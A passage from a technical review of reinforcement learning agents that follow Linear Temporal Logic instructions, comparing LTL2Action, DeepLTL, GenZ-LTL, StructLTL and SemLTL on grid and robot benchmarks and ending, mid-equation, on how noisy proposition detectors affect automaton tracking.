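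In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) use a reasoning module that splits the instruction into lists of single goals and passes the next goal to a neural network. If the instruction is to get wood and then grass, or else iron and then an axe, the first goal is "wood or iron". If the agent gets wood, the module discards the other list and the next goal is grass. The network only has to learn single goals because the module handles any longer combination.

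In one setting, León and colleagues trained agents on only six objects, then tested them with new objects on maps with one rewarding and one penalized object. An agent that follows instructions should score high when the instruction names the rewarding object and low when it names the other. A random walk scores 1. A network whose image-processing layers matched the squares of the grid scored 3.25 and 0.26. A standard network designed for Atari games scored 3.89 and 3.92, so the instruction had little effect on its behavior. The matched network also followed instructions of the form "something other than this object", scoring 2.20 and 0.44.

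The language in these experiments is weaker than LTL. It can only describe goals to reach, so it has no equivalent of G ¬nail. Another drawback is that the division of labour keeps the network from learning what comes after the current goal.

### Myopic policies

A policy is myopic if it pursues the next subgoal without considering what must come after it. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room has a blue square and a red square, and the other has a blue square and a green square. The task is either F(blue ∧ F red) or F(blue ∧ F green), with equal probability.

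Both tasks begin with blue, so a myopic agent acts the same way in both. If it enters the room with the red square with probability p, its chance of success is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever the value of p. More training can't improve this. An agent that receives the whole formula can choose the right room every time.

Myopia often causes a detour instead of a failure. In an example from *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022), the agent has to collect wood, then a diamond, then an axe. The nearest wood lies in the wrong direction, so taking it makes the whole trip longer, and an agent with only 12 moves can then no longer finish the task. The same problem occurs in simulated robots that pursue one subgoal at a time with no formula to follow. In *VaDar*, a 2026 paper on robot manipulation, a robot puts a kettle on a tray without leaving room for a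 mug, then knocks the kettle off the counter when it tries to add the mug.

Xu and Fekri trace the problem to propositions that are true in more than one state. If the grid has only one key and nothing else changes, every route to the key ends in the same state, so taking the shortest route to the key and then the shortest route to the door is optimal. With two keys, the agent has to consider which one is better placed for the door. LPOPL does this because its update for F(key ∧ X F door) uses the value of F door at the square where the agent finds the key.

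Xu and Fekri's remedy is to train each skill with the list of subgoals that follow it. LTL2Action gives the agent the entire remaining formula.

### Progression step by step

Let σ be the set of propositions that are true at the current step. The function prog(σ, φ) returns what remains of φ after that step:

- prog(σ, p) = true if p is in σ, and false otherwise.
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ).
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ).
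- prog(σ, X φ) = φ.
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The last rule reflects the two ways to satisfy φ U ψ. Either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the whole condition carries over to the next step. The rules for F and G follow from their definitions:

- prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ.
- prog(σ, G φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ.

Take the running example, F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail. On an empty square, key becomes false and ¬nail becomes true, which leaves the formula unchanged. On the key's square, key becomes true and X F door becomes F door, so the first part turns into

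F door ∨ F(key ∧ X F door).

Any trace that satisfies the right-hand side also satisfies F door, so this simplifies to F door. LTL2Action uses the Spot library for such simplifications. The agent now has F door ∧ G ¬nail left to satisfy, and when it reaches the door, only G ¬nail remains.

This last formula is a problem, because LTL2Action gives a reward of 1 only when the formula becomes true, and no finite number of nail-free steps turns G ¬nail into true. An agent that got the key and reached the door without touching a nail would earn nothing. The person can solve this by asking the agent to avoid nails only until it reaches the door:

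¬nail U (key ∧ (¬nail U door)).

This formula is co-safe, and since the episode ends at the door, it asks for the same behaviour in the grid. Its progression looks like this:

| The agent's square | What remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| empty | ¬nail U (key ∧ (¬nail U door)) | 0 |
| key | ¬nail U door | 0 |
| door, after the key | true | 1 |
| nail, at any point before that | false | −1 |

Each progressed formula corresponds to an automaton state, as Cloete and colleagues also note, so only the difference in format matters for new tasks. An automaton label such as q₁ is arbitrary, while the formula "¬nail U door" describes the same remaining task whether the agent started by fetching a key, a cookie or nothing.

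### The Taskable MDP

Vaezipoor and colleagues combine the environment and the formulas into one learning problem, which they call a Taskable MDP. Its states are pairs (s, φ) of an environment state and a remaining formula. Each episode starts with a formula drawn at random from a large set Φ. An action a leads from (s, φ) to (s′, φ′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if φ′ = prog(L(s, a), φ), and with probability 0 otherwise. The labelling function L here depends on the action as well as the state. The episode ends when the formula becomes true or false, or when the environment reaches a final state.

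This is a product MDP for all the formulas in Φ at once. Their main theorem is that, for every formula in Φ, an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair earns the same expected discounted reward as the best policy that can use the entire history.

The proof starts from Bacchus and Kabanza's result that a trace satisfies φ from step i onward exactly when it satisfies prog(σᵢ, φ) from step i + 1 onward. Here σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. The rewards in the Taskable MDP therefore match the original rewards at every step, and any policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other with the same expected reward. Every MDP has an optimal policy that uses no memory, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the history.

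The composed networks of Kuo and colleagues lack this advantage. The formula they are given stays the same throughout the episode, so their recurrent parts have to learn to track what the agent has already done.

The theorem concerns discounted reward, not the probability of satisfying the formula, so the optimal policy may take a risky shortcut instead of a slower route that always works. It also doesn't guarantee that training a neural network will produce that policy.

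### Turning a formula into numbers

The agent has three trainable parts. One processes the observation, another turns the remaining formula into a list of numbers, and the third combines their outputs to choose an action. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

For the formula, their preferred design is a graph neural network that works on the syntax tree. In the tree for ¬nail U door, U is at the top with ¬ and door below it, and nail is below ¬. Each node v starts with a vector x_v that identifies its operator or proposition. The network then updates all the vectors together:

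x_v ← f( Σ_r (1/|N_r(v)|) Σ_{u ∈ N_r(v)} W_r x_u ).

N_r(v) is the set of nodes with an edge of type r into v, W_r is a learned matrix for that type, and f is a nonlinear function. One of the four edge types connects each node to itself. The other three connect operands to their operators, with one type for the operand of a one-place operator and one each for the left and right operands of a two-place operator. The left and right operands need separate matrices because ¬nail U door and door U ¬nail mean different things.

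Information moves up one level per round. In the example, ¬ receives the vector for nail in the first round and passes it on to U in the second. The vector at the top after eight rounds is used to represent the whole formula, so the network misses anything more than eight levels down. When the formula for a six-step avoidance task is written out in full, the final target is 11 levels down. Vaezipoor and colleagues found that this caused no apparent trouble, since progression removes completed steps and brings later ones closer to the top.

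The network has to learn what U and F mean from rewards while the agent is also learning to move around, so Vaezipoor and colleagues added pretraining in an environment called LTLBootcamp. It has a single state, and each action makes one chosen proposition true. For ¬nail U (key ∧ (¬nail U door)), the best choice is key and then door. Choosing nail fails the task at once, and choosing door first wastes a step. The agent learns how formulas work without having to navigate a map, much as in the Symbol domain. Training in the real environment then starts from the pretrained formula network.

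### Results on new and larger formulas

Most of the experiments took place in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters. Each letter appears on two squares, so the agent can choose which one to go to, and a short-sighted choice can leave it worse off later. An episode lasts at most 75 steps.

Vaezipoor and colleagues generated two kinds of task:

- Partially ordered tasks have one to four sequences of up to five letters each. The agent must follow the order within each sequence but can work on all of them in parallel. There are more than 5 × 10³⁹ such tasks.
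- Avoidance tasks have one or two sequences of up to three letters each, and each step also has a letter to avoid until it is done. There are more than 970 million of them.

Training lasted 20 million steps. Even if the agent had received a new formula at every step, it would have seen fewer than one in 10³² of the partially ordered tasks and about 2% of the avoidance tasks. Nearly every test formula was therefore new to it, though all of them combined the same 12 letters in the same patterns as the training formulas.

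The researchers also tested agents on tasks larger than any in training. For avoidance tasks, they increased the length from three steps to six, or the number of parallel sequences from two to three. For partially ordered tasks, they increased the length from five to 15, or the number of sequences from four to 12. The table shows the average total reward over 30 training runs with 100 test episodes each. Success counts as 1, failure as −1 and running out of time as 0.

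| Agent | Avoidance: as in training | Longer | More in parallel | Partially ordered: as in training | Longer | More in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, progression, pretraining | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph network, progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
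| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Progression made the largest difference, raising the reward on ordinary avoidance tasks from 0.32 to 0.89 with the same type of formula encoder. The graph network mattered most for longer formulas, where the reward fell to 0.42 and 0.29 with the recurrent encoder, which reads the formula as a string of symbols.

The longer avoidance tasks were easier in one respect, because they had a single sequence while training tasks had one or two. This may be why the graph network did as well on them as on ordinary tasks. A third parallel sequence was much harder. A reward of 0.64 means that the agent succeeded between 64% and 82% of the time, depending on how many of the other episodes failed and how many ran out of time. An agent that handles longer formulas therefore won't necessarily handle formulas with more parallel sequences. With several sequences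 in parallel, the agent has to avoid several letters at once, and one sequence may forbid a letter that another requires.

The myopic agent completed every partially ordered task of ordinary size, which is better than the locking doors might suggest. Its reasoning module indicated which letters would advance the formula and which would make it impossible to satisfy. However, its discounted reward was 0.40, against 0.47 for the graph network without pretraining, which corresponds to finishing in about 15 steps instead of 12. The myopic agent learned faster at first, but every agent with progression eventually overtook it. Vaezipoor and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect the myopic agent to generalize better, because a policy for single goals is easier to learn.

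Pretraining sped up learning with both kinds of encoder but added little to the final scores. Training with a recurrent encoder was two to three times faster than with the graph network.

In the second environment, ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers and accelerates on a plane with eight coloured zones, two of each colour, which it senses with lidar. The graph network solved almost all tasks, while the myopic agent and the agent without progression often ran out of time. Longer tasks gave too little reward to learn from, so these had only one or two steps, and the evidence for large formulas comes entirely from the letter grid.

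### What LTL2Action cannot do

LTL2Action assumes event detectors that never make mistakes. If a detector missed the agent picking up the key, progression would leave the agent searching for a key it already had.

It also assumes a fixed vocabulary, since the network learns each proposition as a separate symbol. In a small additional experiment, Vaezipoor and colleagues represented each letter by a random vector, the same one on the map and in the formula. On two-step avoidance tasks that used only new letters, the agent's average return was 0.61, compared with −0.37 for random actions. The agent could match a symbol in the formula to the same symbol on the map, which is easier than recognizing a new kind of object from a description.

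Later methods have overtaken LTL2Action, as Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) found in *Jaxolotl*, a benchmark that compares it with five of them.

The restriction to co-safe formulas is harder to remove because it comes from progression itself. For example, G F blue requires the agent to keep returning to blue. After an empty square, it progresses to F blue ∧ G F blue, which simplifies to G F blue. After a blue square, it also progresses to G F blue. The formula is the same whether the agent has just visited blue or has never been there, so it doesn't record progress, and the agent never receives a reward. Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, return instead to Büchi automata, which make the order of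 events explicit and can register each new visit to blue.

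## How do automaton-based agents carry out unseen formulas, including tasks that never end?

An automaton can track a task that never ends, such as G F blue ∧ G F green, but arbitrary state labels such as q₁ don't carry over to new formulas. DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate's method, instead describes each automaton state by the routes from it to acceptance. Each route is a list of things to reach and things to avoid, and the list means the same thing whichever formula it came from.

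### How DeepLTL follows a new formula

The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences and never sees a formula during training. A reach-avoid sequence is an ordered list of conditions to bring about, each with the conditions to avoid in the meantime. Each episode starts with a new sequence, and the agent earns 1 for completing it and −1 for satisfying a condition it should currently avoid. The sequences get longer as the agent improves, growing from one step to three in LetterWorld, the 7 × 7 grid of letters from the LTL2Action experiments. Training also produces a value function V(s, σ), which estimates how well the agent will do from state s if it follows sequence σ.

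Given a new formula, DeepLTL works through five steps:

1. Build an LDBA for the formula.
2. Search it for accepting cycles, which are loops that contain an accepting state, and list every path from the current automaton state into such a loop.
3. Turn each path into a reach-avoid sequence. For each transition on the path, the sequence lists what would cause it and what would take the automaton somewhere else.
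4. Choose the sequence with the highest V(s, σ).
5. Follow that sequence until the automaton state changes, then choose again from the new state.

Suppose the agent in the grid should fetch a key and a cookie in either order and never step on a nail:

F key ∧ F cookie ∧ G ¬nail.

The automaton has a start state q₀, a state for having only the key, a state for having only the cookie, an accepting state for having both, and a dead state. Once the agent has both objects, the automaton stays in the accepting state for as long as the agent avoids nails, so this loop is the accepting cycle. Two paths lead to it:

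| Path | First | Second | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key first | reach a key; avoid nails and cookies | reach a cookie; avoid nails | avoid nails |
| Cookie first | reach a cookie; avoid nails and keys | reach a key; avoid nails | avoid nails |

The first step of each path is too strict about what to avoid. Taking a cookie on the way to a key does no harm, but it takes the automaton off the chosen path, so the cookie is on the list of things to avoid. DeepLTL therefore keeps an item on the list only if running into it would lower the value by at least a set threshold (0.4 in the experiments). This removes the cookie but keeps nails, which lead to a dead state that the automaton can't leave.

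Suppose there is a key three squares to the agent's left, a cookie four squares to its right, and a second key just beyond the cookie. An agent that heads for the nearest useful object takes the key on the left, then walks seven squares to the cookie, for a total of 10 moves. Taking the cookie first needs only five. With LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94, a well-trained agent would value the cookie-first sequence at about 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73. The best key-first plan walks past the cookie to the second key and then steps back, which takes six moves and has a value of about 0.69. (This ignores the "from then on" entries, which affect both sequences equally.) DeepLTL chooses the cookie. When the agent gets it, the automaton changes state and only a key is still needed.

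The final entry never ends, so the program cuts off each sequence after a fixed number of visits to accepting states. For G F blue ∧ G F green, the sequence becomes blue, green, blue, green. The agent never runs out of instructions because the program computes a new sequence whenever the automaton changes state.

For F G blue, the agent must also choose when the LDBA jumps to the state that requires blue from then on. The program blocks the jump while the agent is outside the blue region, because jumping there would fail immediately.

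DeepLTL discounts every time step, so it may learn policies that finish sooner but are somewhat less likely to satisfy the formula. Jackermeier and Abate describe a variant that uses eventual discounting, which doesn't discount the steps between visits to accepting states, but they leave testing it to future work.

### What DeepLTL achieved

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL. GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu, Mao and Zhu, learns to reach single propositions and plans a route through a Büchi automaton. They trained every agent five times, for 15 million steps each time. They tested the agents in LetterWorld, in the coloured zones of ZoneEnv, and in FlatWorld, where coloured regions overlap.

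On 16 complex finite formulas, DeepLTL succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL did as well on some formulas but nearly always failed on others. DeepLTL also tended to be faster. For F(green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)) ∧ F magenta in ZoneEnv, it needed 303 steps on average, compared with 424 for LTL2Action and 452 for GCRL-LTL.

It also handled longer tasks than it had trained on. After training on sequences of at most three steps, it visited 12 letters in order 98% of the time. On six-step tasks with a letter to avoid at each step, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action.

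Choosing a sequence by its value also helps with safety. In one ZoneEnv layout, the agent had to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and then go to magenta. The placement of the blue zones made green riskier to reach. GCRL-LTL plans its route without accounting for the zones it must avoid, so it headed for green and succeeded only 9% of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 50% of the time and DeepLTL 80%.

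LTL2Action can't learn unending tasks, so DeepLTL is compared only with GCRL-LTL on them. On G F blue ∧ G F green, DeepLTL completed 4.2 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL completed 3.1. On F G blue, DeepLTL stayed in the blue zone for an average of 563 steps after the jump, and GCRL-LTL stayed for 266.

### GenZ-LTL: one subgoal at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that a policy shouldn't receive the whole sequence of subgoals. An agent trained on sequences of two or three steps has never seen a sequence of eight, though it may have seen each step. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also extracts reach-avoid subgoals from a Büchi automaton, but it gives the policy only the current one. During training, the agent gets a new random subgoal whenever it completes the last, so it learns to start each subgoal from wherever the previous one ended.

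GenZ-LTL also makes avoidance a hard constraint, whereas DeepLTL uses a penalty of −1 that can be worth risking. For example, under DeepLTL with a discount factor of 0.94, a five-move route with a 10% risk of hitting a nail scores at least 0.9 × 0.94⁵ − 0.1 ≈ 0.56, while a safe 15-move route scores only 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.40. GenZ-LTL uses a second value function to estimate the worst violation the agent will commit from each state. Where a safe policy exists, the agent maximizes its reward among safe policies, which rules out the five-move route in this example. Elsewhere, it minimizes the violation.

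In practice, neural networks estimate both the risk of a violation and the weight the agent gives it in each state. The constraint therefore shapes what the agent learns but doesn't block unsafe actions as a shield would.

The third idea is to simplify what the agent observes. In LetterWorld, a subgoal has one letter to reach and any selection of the other 11 to avoid, which gives 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 possible subgoals. Once the subgoal is fixed, it no longer matters which letter is which, so GenZ-LTL shows the agent only whether each square is "reach", "avoid" or "neutral". In the grid with the key, the same policy could fetch a key while avoiding nails or fetch a cookie while avoiding holes. In ZoneEnv, the agent normally has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL reduces them to one set for the target and one for the nearest thing to avoid in each direction.

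Finally, GenZ-LTL can abandon a subgoal. Guo and colleagues tested this with ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) on maps where blue and green never overlap. The blue and green zones were closer than magenta, so agents usually tried for the impossible combination first, and the other methods got stuck there. GenZ-LTL switches to the next option after a time limit, which is based on the longest time a subgoal took at the end of training. If no options remain, it reports failure, even though a different order of subgoals might have worked.

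### GenZ-LTL against DeepLTL

Guo and colleagues tested both methods on eight formulas from DeepLTL's evaluation and eight longer ones. Each value in the table is an average over four formulas, and the step counts include only successful runs.

| Formulas | DeepLTL: success | GenZ-LTL: success | DeepLTL: steps | GenZ-LTL: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from DeepLTL's tests | 0.87 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
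| LetterWorld, longer | 0.76 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| ZoneEnv, from DeepLTL's tests | 0.91 | 0.99 | 220 | 255 |
| ZoneEnv, longer | 0.87 | 0.98 | 505 | 409 |

The LetterWorld gap may be partly due to Guo and colleagues making every policy deterministic. On a small grid, a deterministic agent that returns to an earlier position can repeat the same loop until time runs out. On F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, DeepLTL succeeded every time in its own paper but only 87% of the time in their tests, and the failures were timeouts rather than violations. In ZoneEnv, the two papers' success rates for DeepLTL agree to within 0.02, so GenZ-LTL's lead there is more convincing.

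GenZ-LTL's lead over DeepLTL was larger on unending tasks. One task was to keep visiting blue and green forever without touching yellow or magenta. Over 10,000 steps, GenZ-LTL averaged 55 rounds to DeepLTL's 30. It broke the safety rule in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL, though 7% is still high for a "hard" constraint.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is myopic, but they believe the real difficulty is the number of ways propositions can combine, not the structure of the formula. Their tests support this for worlds where myopia does little harm. In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, visiting one letter or zone never removes another, so an agent that takes subgoals in a poor order usually just walks further.

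### StructLTL: compact conditions and a view of what comes next

Jackermeier and colleagues agree that combinations of propositions are a problem, but their method, StructLTL, keeps the whole sequence and changes how the agent receives it.

DeepLTL lists every combination of propositions that causes a transition. In a warehouse with three separate regions, where the agent may carry a crate, a vase, both or neither, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations (counting "in no region" as a fourth location). The agent is carrying a crate in eight of them. DeepLTL therefore represents "pick up a crate" as a list of those eight combinations and has to learn the meaning of each one separately.

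StructLTL replaces the list with the shortest Boolean formula that covers it, which here is "crate". With propositions a, b, c and d, for example, the list {a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d} becomes a ∧ ¬c. StructLTL finds these formulas with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool for simplifying digital circuits. Each formula is an "or" of "and" clauses, and the network follows this structure by combining the propositions in each clause, then combining the clauses. An agent that has learned "crate" and "region B" is therefore better prepared for "crate ∧ region B". If a transition allows several alternatives, StructLTL makes a separate sequence for each and uses the value function to choose among them.

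Jackermeier and colleagues encoded the formulas with a graph neural network in a 2025 workshop version, which they tested in a chess-like world. When they tried this kind of encoder in the warehouse, it learned quickly at first but became unstable as training continued.

To look ahead, StructLTL uses attention, which lets the network combine information from the whole sequence with the current subgoal. The weight on step i is proportional to

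exp(q · kᵢ/√d − m(i − 1)),

where q is a vector computed from the current subgoal, kᵢ is a vector computed from step i, d is their length, and m controls how quickly interest in later steps fades. With m = 0.5, the value for ZoneEnv, the second step gets e^−0.5 ≈ 61% of the weight it would have without the penalty, and the third gets 37%. If a later step matters a great deal, the first term can outweigh the penalty.

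### When an early choice closes off a later goal

To test whether looking ahead matters, Jackermeier and colleagues changed one rule in ZoneEnv. When the agent first enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the episode, so a task that requires both colours is possible only if the agent visits green first. The automaton for F purple ∧ F green is built only from the formula, so it doesn't encode this rule and allows either order. DeepLTL and StructLTL can learn that the order matters because their value functions score whole sequences, and "purple, then green" gets a low value because it always fails in training. GenZ-LTL scores only the next subgoal, and purple on its own is as easy to reach as green, so its scores give no reason to visit green first.

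The table shows success rates on six such tasks. The "random order" column gives the expected success rate of an agent that picks at random among the colours that would currently advance the formula.

| Task | Random order | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(green ∧ (¬red U yellow)) ∧ F purple | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| F(yellow ∨ purple ∨ red) ∧ (¬yellow U green) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
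| F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| F purple ∧ F green | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| F purple ∧ F(red ∧ F(yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

GenZ-LTL's results almost exactly match those expected from choosing the order at random. In the last task, the agent has to choose red, then yellow, then green over purple. With even odds each time, it succeeds with probability (1/2)³ ≈ 0.13. GenZ-LTL goes to whichever zone looks easiest to reach, and because the layouts are random, that zone is purple about half the time.

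The most likely cause is the missing information about later subgoals, not the simplified observations. A version of GenZ-LTL with ordinary observations still scored 0.52, 0.59 and 0.50 on the first three tasks. A version of StructLTL that received only the current subgoal also learned quickly and then stopped improving, while the full version overtook it.

On five tasks where purple didn't determine the order, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL succeeded about equally often, with success rates of 0.92 to 1.00 for GenZ-LTL and 0.93 to 0.99 for StructLTL. GenZ-LTL took 3% to 20% fewer steps, so its simplified observations make learning easier.

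The two papers differ, however, on which method is faster. For the task "visit blue, but not before green, and visit yellow after green", Guo and colleagues measured 380 steps for GenZ-LTL and 328 for DeepLTL. Jackermeier and colleagues used the same task with red in place of blue and measured 179 steps for GenZ-LTL and 276 for DeepLTL. They retrained all the methods with their own code and for more training steps, so differences in training may matter more here than differences between the methods.

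Whether to plan for one subgoal or many therefore depends on the environment. If reaching one goal never prevents the agent from reaching another, working on one subgoal at a time is simpler and at least as reliable. If it sometimes does, the agent needs to know what comes later, however well it handles single subgoals. A person often can't tell from the formula which kind of environment the agent is in. For example, F purple ∧ F green requires the agent to reach both colors eventually, but doesn't show whether reaching one can make the other unreachable.

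### Crates, vases and unseen combinations

In Jackermeier and colleagues' warehouse, the agent drives between regions A and B and a door, and picks up and drops crates and vases. One task was to pick up a crate, carry it to region B without dropping it on the way, and put it down there:

(crate → (crate U region_b)) U (crate ∧ region_b ∧ (region_b U (¬crate ∧ region_b))).

StructLTL succeeded on 95% of attempts, DeepLTL on 67% and GenZ-LTL on 6%. GenZ-LTL was at a disadvantage because its observation reduction doesn't work in the warehouse. The reduction requires the agent to sense every proposition in the same way, so that one reading can replace another, but here the agent senses objects by lidar, gets directions to the regions, and receives a separate signal for whether it is carrying something.

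Across ten finite warehouse tasks, StructLTL's success rates ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and it did best or tied for best on all but one. On that task, which was to visit region A before touching any vase or crate and then go to the door and region B, GenZ-LTL reached 0.93, DeepLTL 0.88 and StructLTL 0.80. The other methods varied more between training runs. For example, on the task of carrying a crate and a vase together to region B and putting both down there, DeepLTL averaged 0.58, with a confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.81.

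In a separate test, the researchers trained agents on conditions with at most two propositions joined by "and", then gave them conditions with three. StructLTL held a crate and a vase in a given region on 95% to 97% of attempts, compared with 70% to 78% for DeepLTL and 57% to 77% for GenZ-LTL. When the agents also had to put both objects down before leaving the region, StructLTL still succeeded on 77% to 96% of attempts, but DeepLTL on only 4% to 12%. This is good evidence that the Boolean formulas help agents combine what they know, though the test conditions had only one more proposition than the longest in training.

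The evaluation also included 18 unending tasks, each run for 1,000 steps. StructLTL did best on 16 of them. On F G red, it spent 646 steps in the accepting state, compared with 563 for DeepLTL and 412 for GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL did best on the simplest patrol, G F red ∧ G F green ∧ G F yellow, completing 4.4 rounds, compared with 3.1 for StructLTL and 2.2 for DeepLTL. Because the runs were finite, they can't establish whether the agents would satisfy the formulas forever.

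### Building the automaton one state at a time

DeepLTL and StructLTL build the whole automaton and list every path to an accepting cycle before the agent moves. There can be far more paths than states. For example, ten errands that can be done in any order need an automaton with 1,024 states, but there are 10! ≈ 3.6 million possible orders.

SemLTL, by Abate and colleagues, avoids the search by building each automaton state only when the agent reaches it. An agent that runs the ten errands one after another passes through only 11 states. Newer translation algorithms make this gradual construction possible by labeling each state with formulas that describe what remains to be done, so the agent can interpret a state without seeing the rest of the automaton.

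The main label is the formula that progression would produce. A second label solves the problem that kept LTL2Action from handling unending tasks. For G F blue, the main label never changes, but the second label is F blue. When the agent reaches blue, the second label becomes true, the automaton records an accepting visit, and the label resets to F blue.

SemLTL then converts the labels into numbers using fixed rules, whereas LTL2Action had to learn what the operators mean. One measure, called trueness, treats each temporal part of a formula as an independent yes-or-no question and gives the share of answers that make the whole formula true. For

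F key ∧ F door ∧ G ¬nail,

all three answers must be yes, so the trueness is 1/8. Reaching the key leaves F door ∧ G ¬nail, with a trueness of 1/4. Stepping on a nail makes the formula false, with a trueness of 0. The agent therefore receives +1/8 for the key, +1/8 for the door, −1/8 for a nail and 0 for an empty square. These numbers describe its situation and aren't rewards. Trueness is only a rough guide, since F key ∧ G ¬key has a trueness of 1/4 although nothing can satisfy it.

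Trueness covers only the next step, so a second measure estimates how important each proposition will be after each of the others. Abate and colleagues tested it in a version of the locking-door example that has one-way conveyor belts instead of doors. With trueness alone, the agent succeeded half the time, no better than guessing. With the second measure, it quickly learned to choose the right room.

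The researchers then compared the methods on families of increasingly large formulas, using five random formulas from each family. "Timeout" means DeepLTL hadn't chosen its first action after 600 seconds.

| Finite tasks | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small formulas | 9 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| LetterWorld, responses to triggers | 300 | 0.74 | timeout | 1.00 | 2.8 |
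| LetterWorld, one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 0.12 | timeout | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| ZoneEnv, small formulas | 9 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| ZoneEnv, a colour to avoid at each step | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5.1 |
| ZoneEnv, one colour to avoid throughout | 1,162 | 0.39 | timeout | 0.79 | 6.7 |

On finite tasks where DeepLTL can finish its search, it does about as well as SemLTL or slightly better. On unending tasks, SemLTL did better in every family where DeepLTL finished. The widest gap was on ZoneEnv tasks that required visiting five colours in order and eventually staying in one for good, where SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting visits and DeepLTL averaged 914. The size of the automaton doesn't predict whether DeepLTL will finish. In its own paper, DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula with 656 automaton states, but in the comparison with SemLTL it timed out on unending tasks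 that averaged only 38 states. Those tasks contain several "whenever this happens, do that" rules, which create many possible paths.

Abate and colleagues didn't test GenZ-LTL or StructLTL. StructLTL would probably time out on the same formulas, because it uses the same search as DeepLTL. Its published running times stay under half a second, but they are for tasks of up to 12 steps in a fixed order, which have few paths to list.

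These experiments test large formulas in small worlds. LetterWorld has 49 squares and 12 letters. ZoneEnv has eight zones in four colours, or eight colours in the SemLTL tests, and the warehouse has five propositions. All the agents are simulated, and the simulator always gives the automaton the correct truth value of each proposition. Even so, StructLTL needed 200 million training steps in the warehouse.

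Larger vocabularies are likely to be harder. When Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of colours in FlatWorld from eight to 20, DeepLTL's success rate generally fell and varied more between training runs. They point out that an agent that fails to learn how to reach one colour will fail every task that requires it.

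## What if the agent cannot tell which propositions are true, or meets new ones?

A simulator can report exactly when the agent is standing on the key, but a robot must infer this from its camera and other sensors. The formula F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail has one exact meaning for every trace, but the labelling function produces the trace, so the formula describes the world only as accurately as the labels do. If the labelling function labels a yellow leaf as a key, an agent that visits the leaf and then the door, and avoids nails, satisfies the formula without doing what the person asked.

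### How a brief error becomes permanent

Suppose a detector wrongly reports "key" in 1% of the steps when there is no key, and these errors are independent. Over 100 such steps, the probability of at least one false report is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A single false report of the key moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁, and no later observation moves it back. The agent stops looking for the key and heads for the door, where the automaton accepts. A false report of a nail is also permanent, because the automaton can't leave the dead state. Missing the key for one step matters less, since the detector will probably report it if the agent waits or comes back. Keeping the chance of a false key report below 1% over 1,000 steps requires a detector that makes this error at most about once in 100,000 steps.

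Real detectors often repeat their errors. If a detector misreads a fixed 1% of squares, an agent that crosses 100 different squares still has a 63% chance of falsely detecting a key, but one that moves among only 10 squares has about a 10% chance. Repeated errors are more dangerous when the detector also determines the reward, because the agent can learn to visit the misread square in every episode.

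Even a good detector's reports are unreliable when the object is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office grid with coffee machines on 2 of its 108 squares. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time, because the other 106 squares can produce false reports. For a single key on the 25 × 50 grid, a report from the same sensor would be correct only 7% of the time.

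### Keeping a belief instead of a state

An agent can allow for such errors by keeping a probability b(q) for each automaton state q. After each observation, it updates them with

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) P(σ | observation),

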